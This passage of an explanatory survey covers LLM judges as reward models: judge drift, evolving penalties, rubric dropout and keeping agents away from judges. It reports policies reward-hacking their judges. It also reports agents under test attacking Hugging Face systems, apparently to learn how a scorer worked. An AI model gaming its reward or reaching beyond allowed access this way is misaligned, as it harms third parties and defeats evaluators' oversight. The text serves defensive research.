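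An outside judge also loses its independence with use. If a developer uses it to score the model every 25 training steps and keeps the highest-rated version, the selection starts to favor versions that benefit from the judge's mistakes. This effect is far weaker than the effect of training on the judge's scores, but it adds up over many runs and settings. Developers can avoid it by reserving one judge, or a set of human ratings, for a single final test.

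### Updating the judge and its criteria

A judge fine-tuned on one set of answers becomes less accurate as the answers it judges change. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to pick the correct solution from pairs written by older, weaker models, then tested them on pairs written by newer, stronger ones. On competition mathematics, accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points across all nine combinations of judge and training method. Retraining on the newer models' solutions raised accuracy on those solutions by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

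In eight of the nine combinations, judges trained on the newer solutions did better on those than on the older ones, so newer solutions don't seem to be inherently harder to judge. The loss therefore comes mostly from the mismatch between the solutions the judge was trained on and the ones it now grades.

The developer may not have to train a new judge each time. When Singh and colleagues trained three of the older judges further on newer solutions, two came within a point of judges trained on those solutions from scratch. New questions were a bigger problem than new models. In 17 of 18 comparisons, the judges did worse on questions that hadn't appeared in their training, by as much as 10.2 points.

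A policy in training should be harder to judge than a newer model, because GRPO reinforces any answers that the judge scores too highly. *EvoRS* (2026) concludes that developers have to test a reward on the answers the policy is currently writing, not only on a fixed set.

Criteria can change during training too. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a language model searches the answers that training is reinforcing for new tricks and writes a penalty for each. A judge then checks every later answer against the current list of penalties. The main reward comes from a preference model, but the same method could add missing negative criteria to a rubric. The method can only respond to tricks that the policy has already started to use and that the language model detects.

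A higher reward doesn't show that a new criterion is an improvement, since a looser criterion also raises the reward. *HarnessRL* (2026) never lets the same model call propose a change and approve it. When a criterion seems to reward a trick, the system regrades recorded answers with a revised rubric and accepts the revision only if their score falls. This is a sensible test, but a rubric that wrongly rejects good answers would also pass it.

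*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves the rubric as written but scores a random selection of its criteria each time, so that a flaw in any one criterion affects fewer updates. The paper reports that this works better than giving more weight to the criteria on which the answers differ most. But a trick that makes the judge credit almost any criterion would still raise the reward, whichever criteria the program selects.

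The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that continually updating the judge can let it and the policy settle together into a new form of reward hacking that is harder to see. Some outside standard has to stay fixed, such as human ratings or problems with answer keys. The survey also notes that models that generate all of their own reward often fail to become reliable judges of themselves without human preference data.

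### Keeping the agent away from the judge

A capable agent might try to find out directly what the judge rewards, rather than only guess. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills attacked systems belonging to the company Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behavior, concludes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seem to have done so mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers. OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand transcripts, but they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and their data lacked a small part of the activity. The agents were also being tested, not trained, so the incident doesn't show that a reward taught them to do this.

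Still, developers have good reason to keep the judge's code, prompt and stored verdicts on machines that the agent can't reach. It also helps to grade a copy of the files after the agent has stopped, as Gandalf does, though the copy can contain text meant to influence the judge.

Isolation protects a judge's code and prompts, but it doesn't stop a policy from exploiting the judge's mistakes, because the judge still has to read the policy's answers and the policy still has to receive the rewards. The small policies in the experiments above learned to exploit their judges from the rewards alone, without access to the judges' code or prompts.
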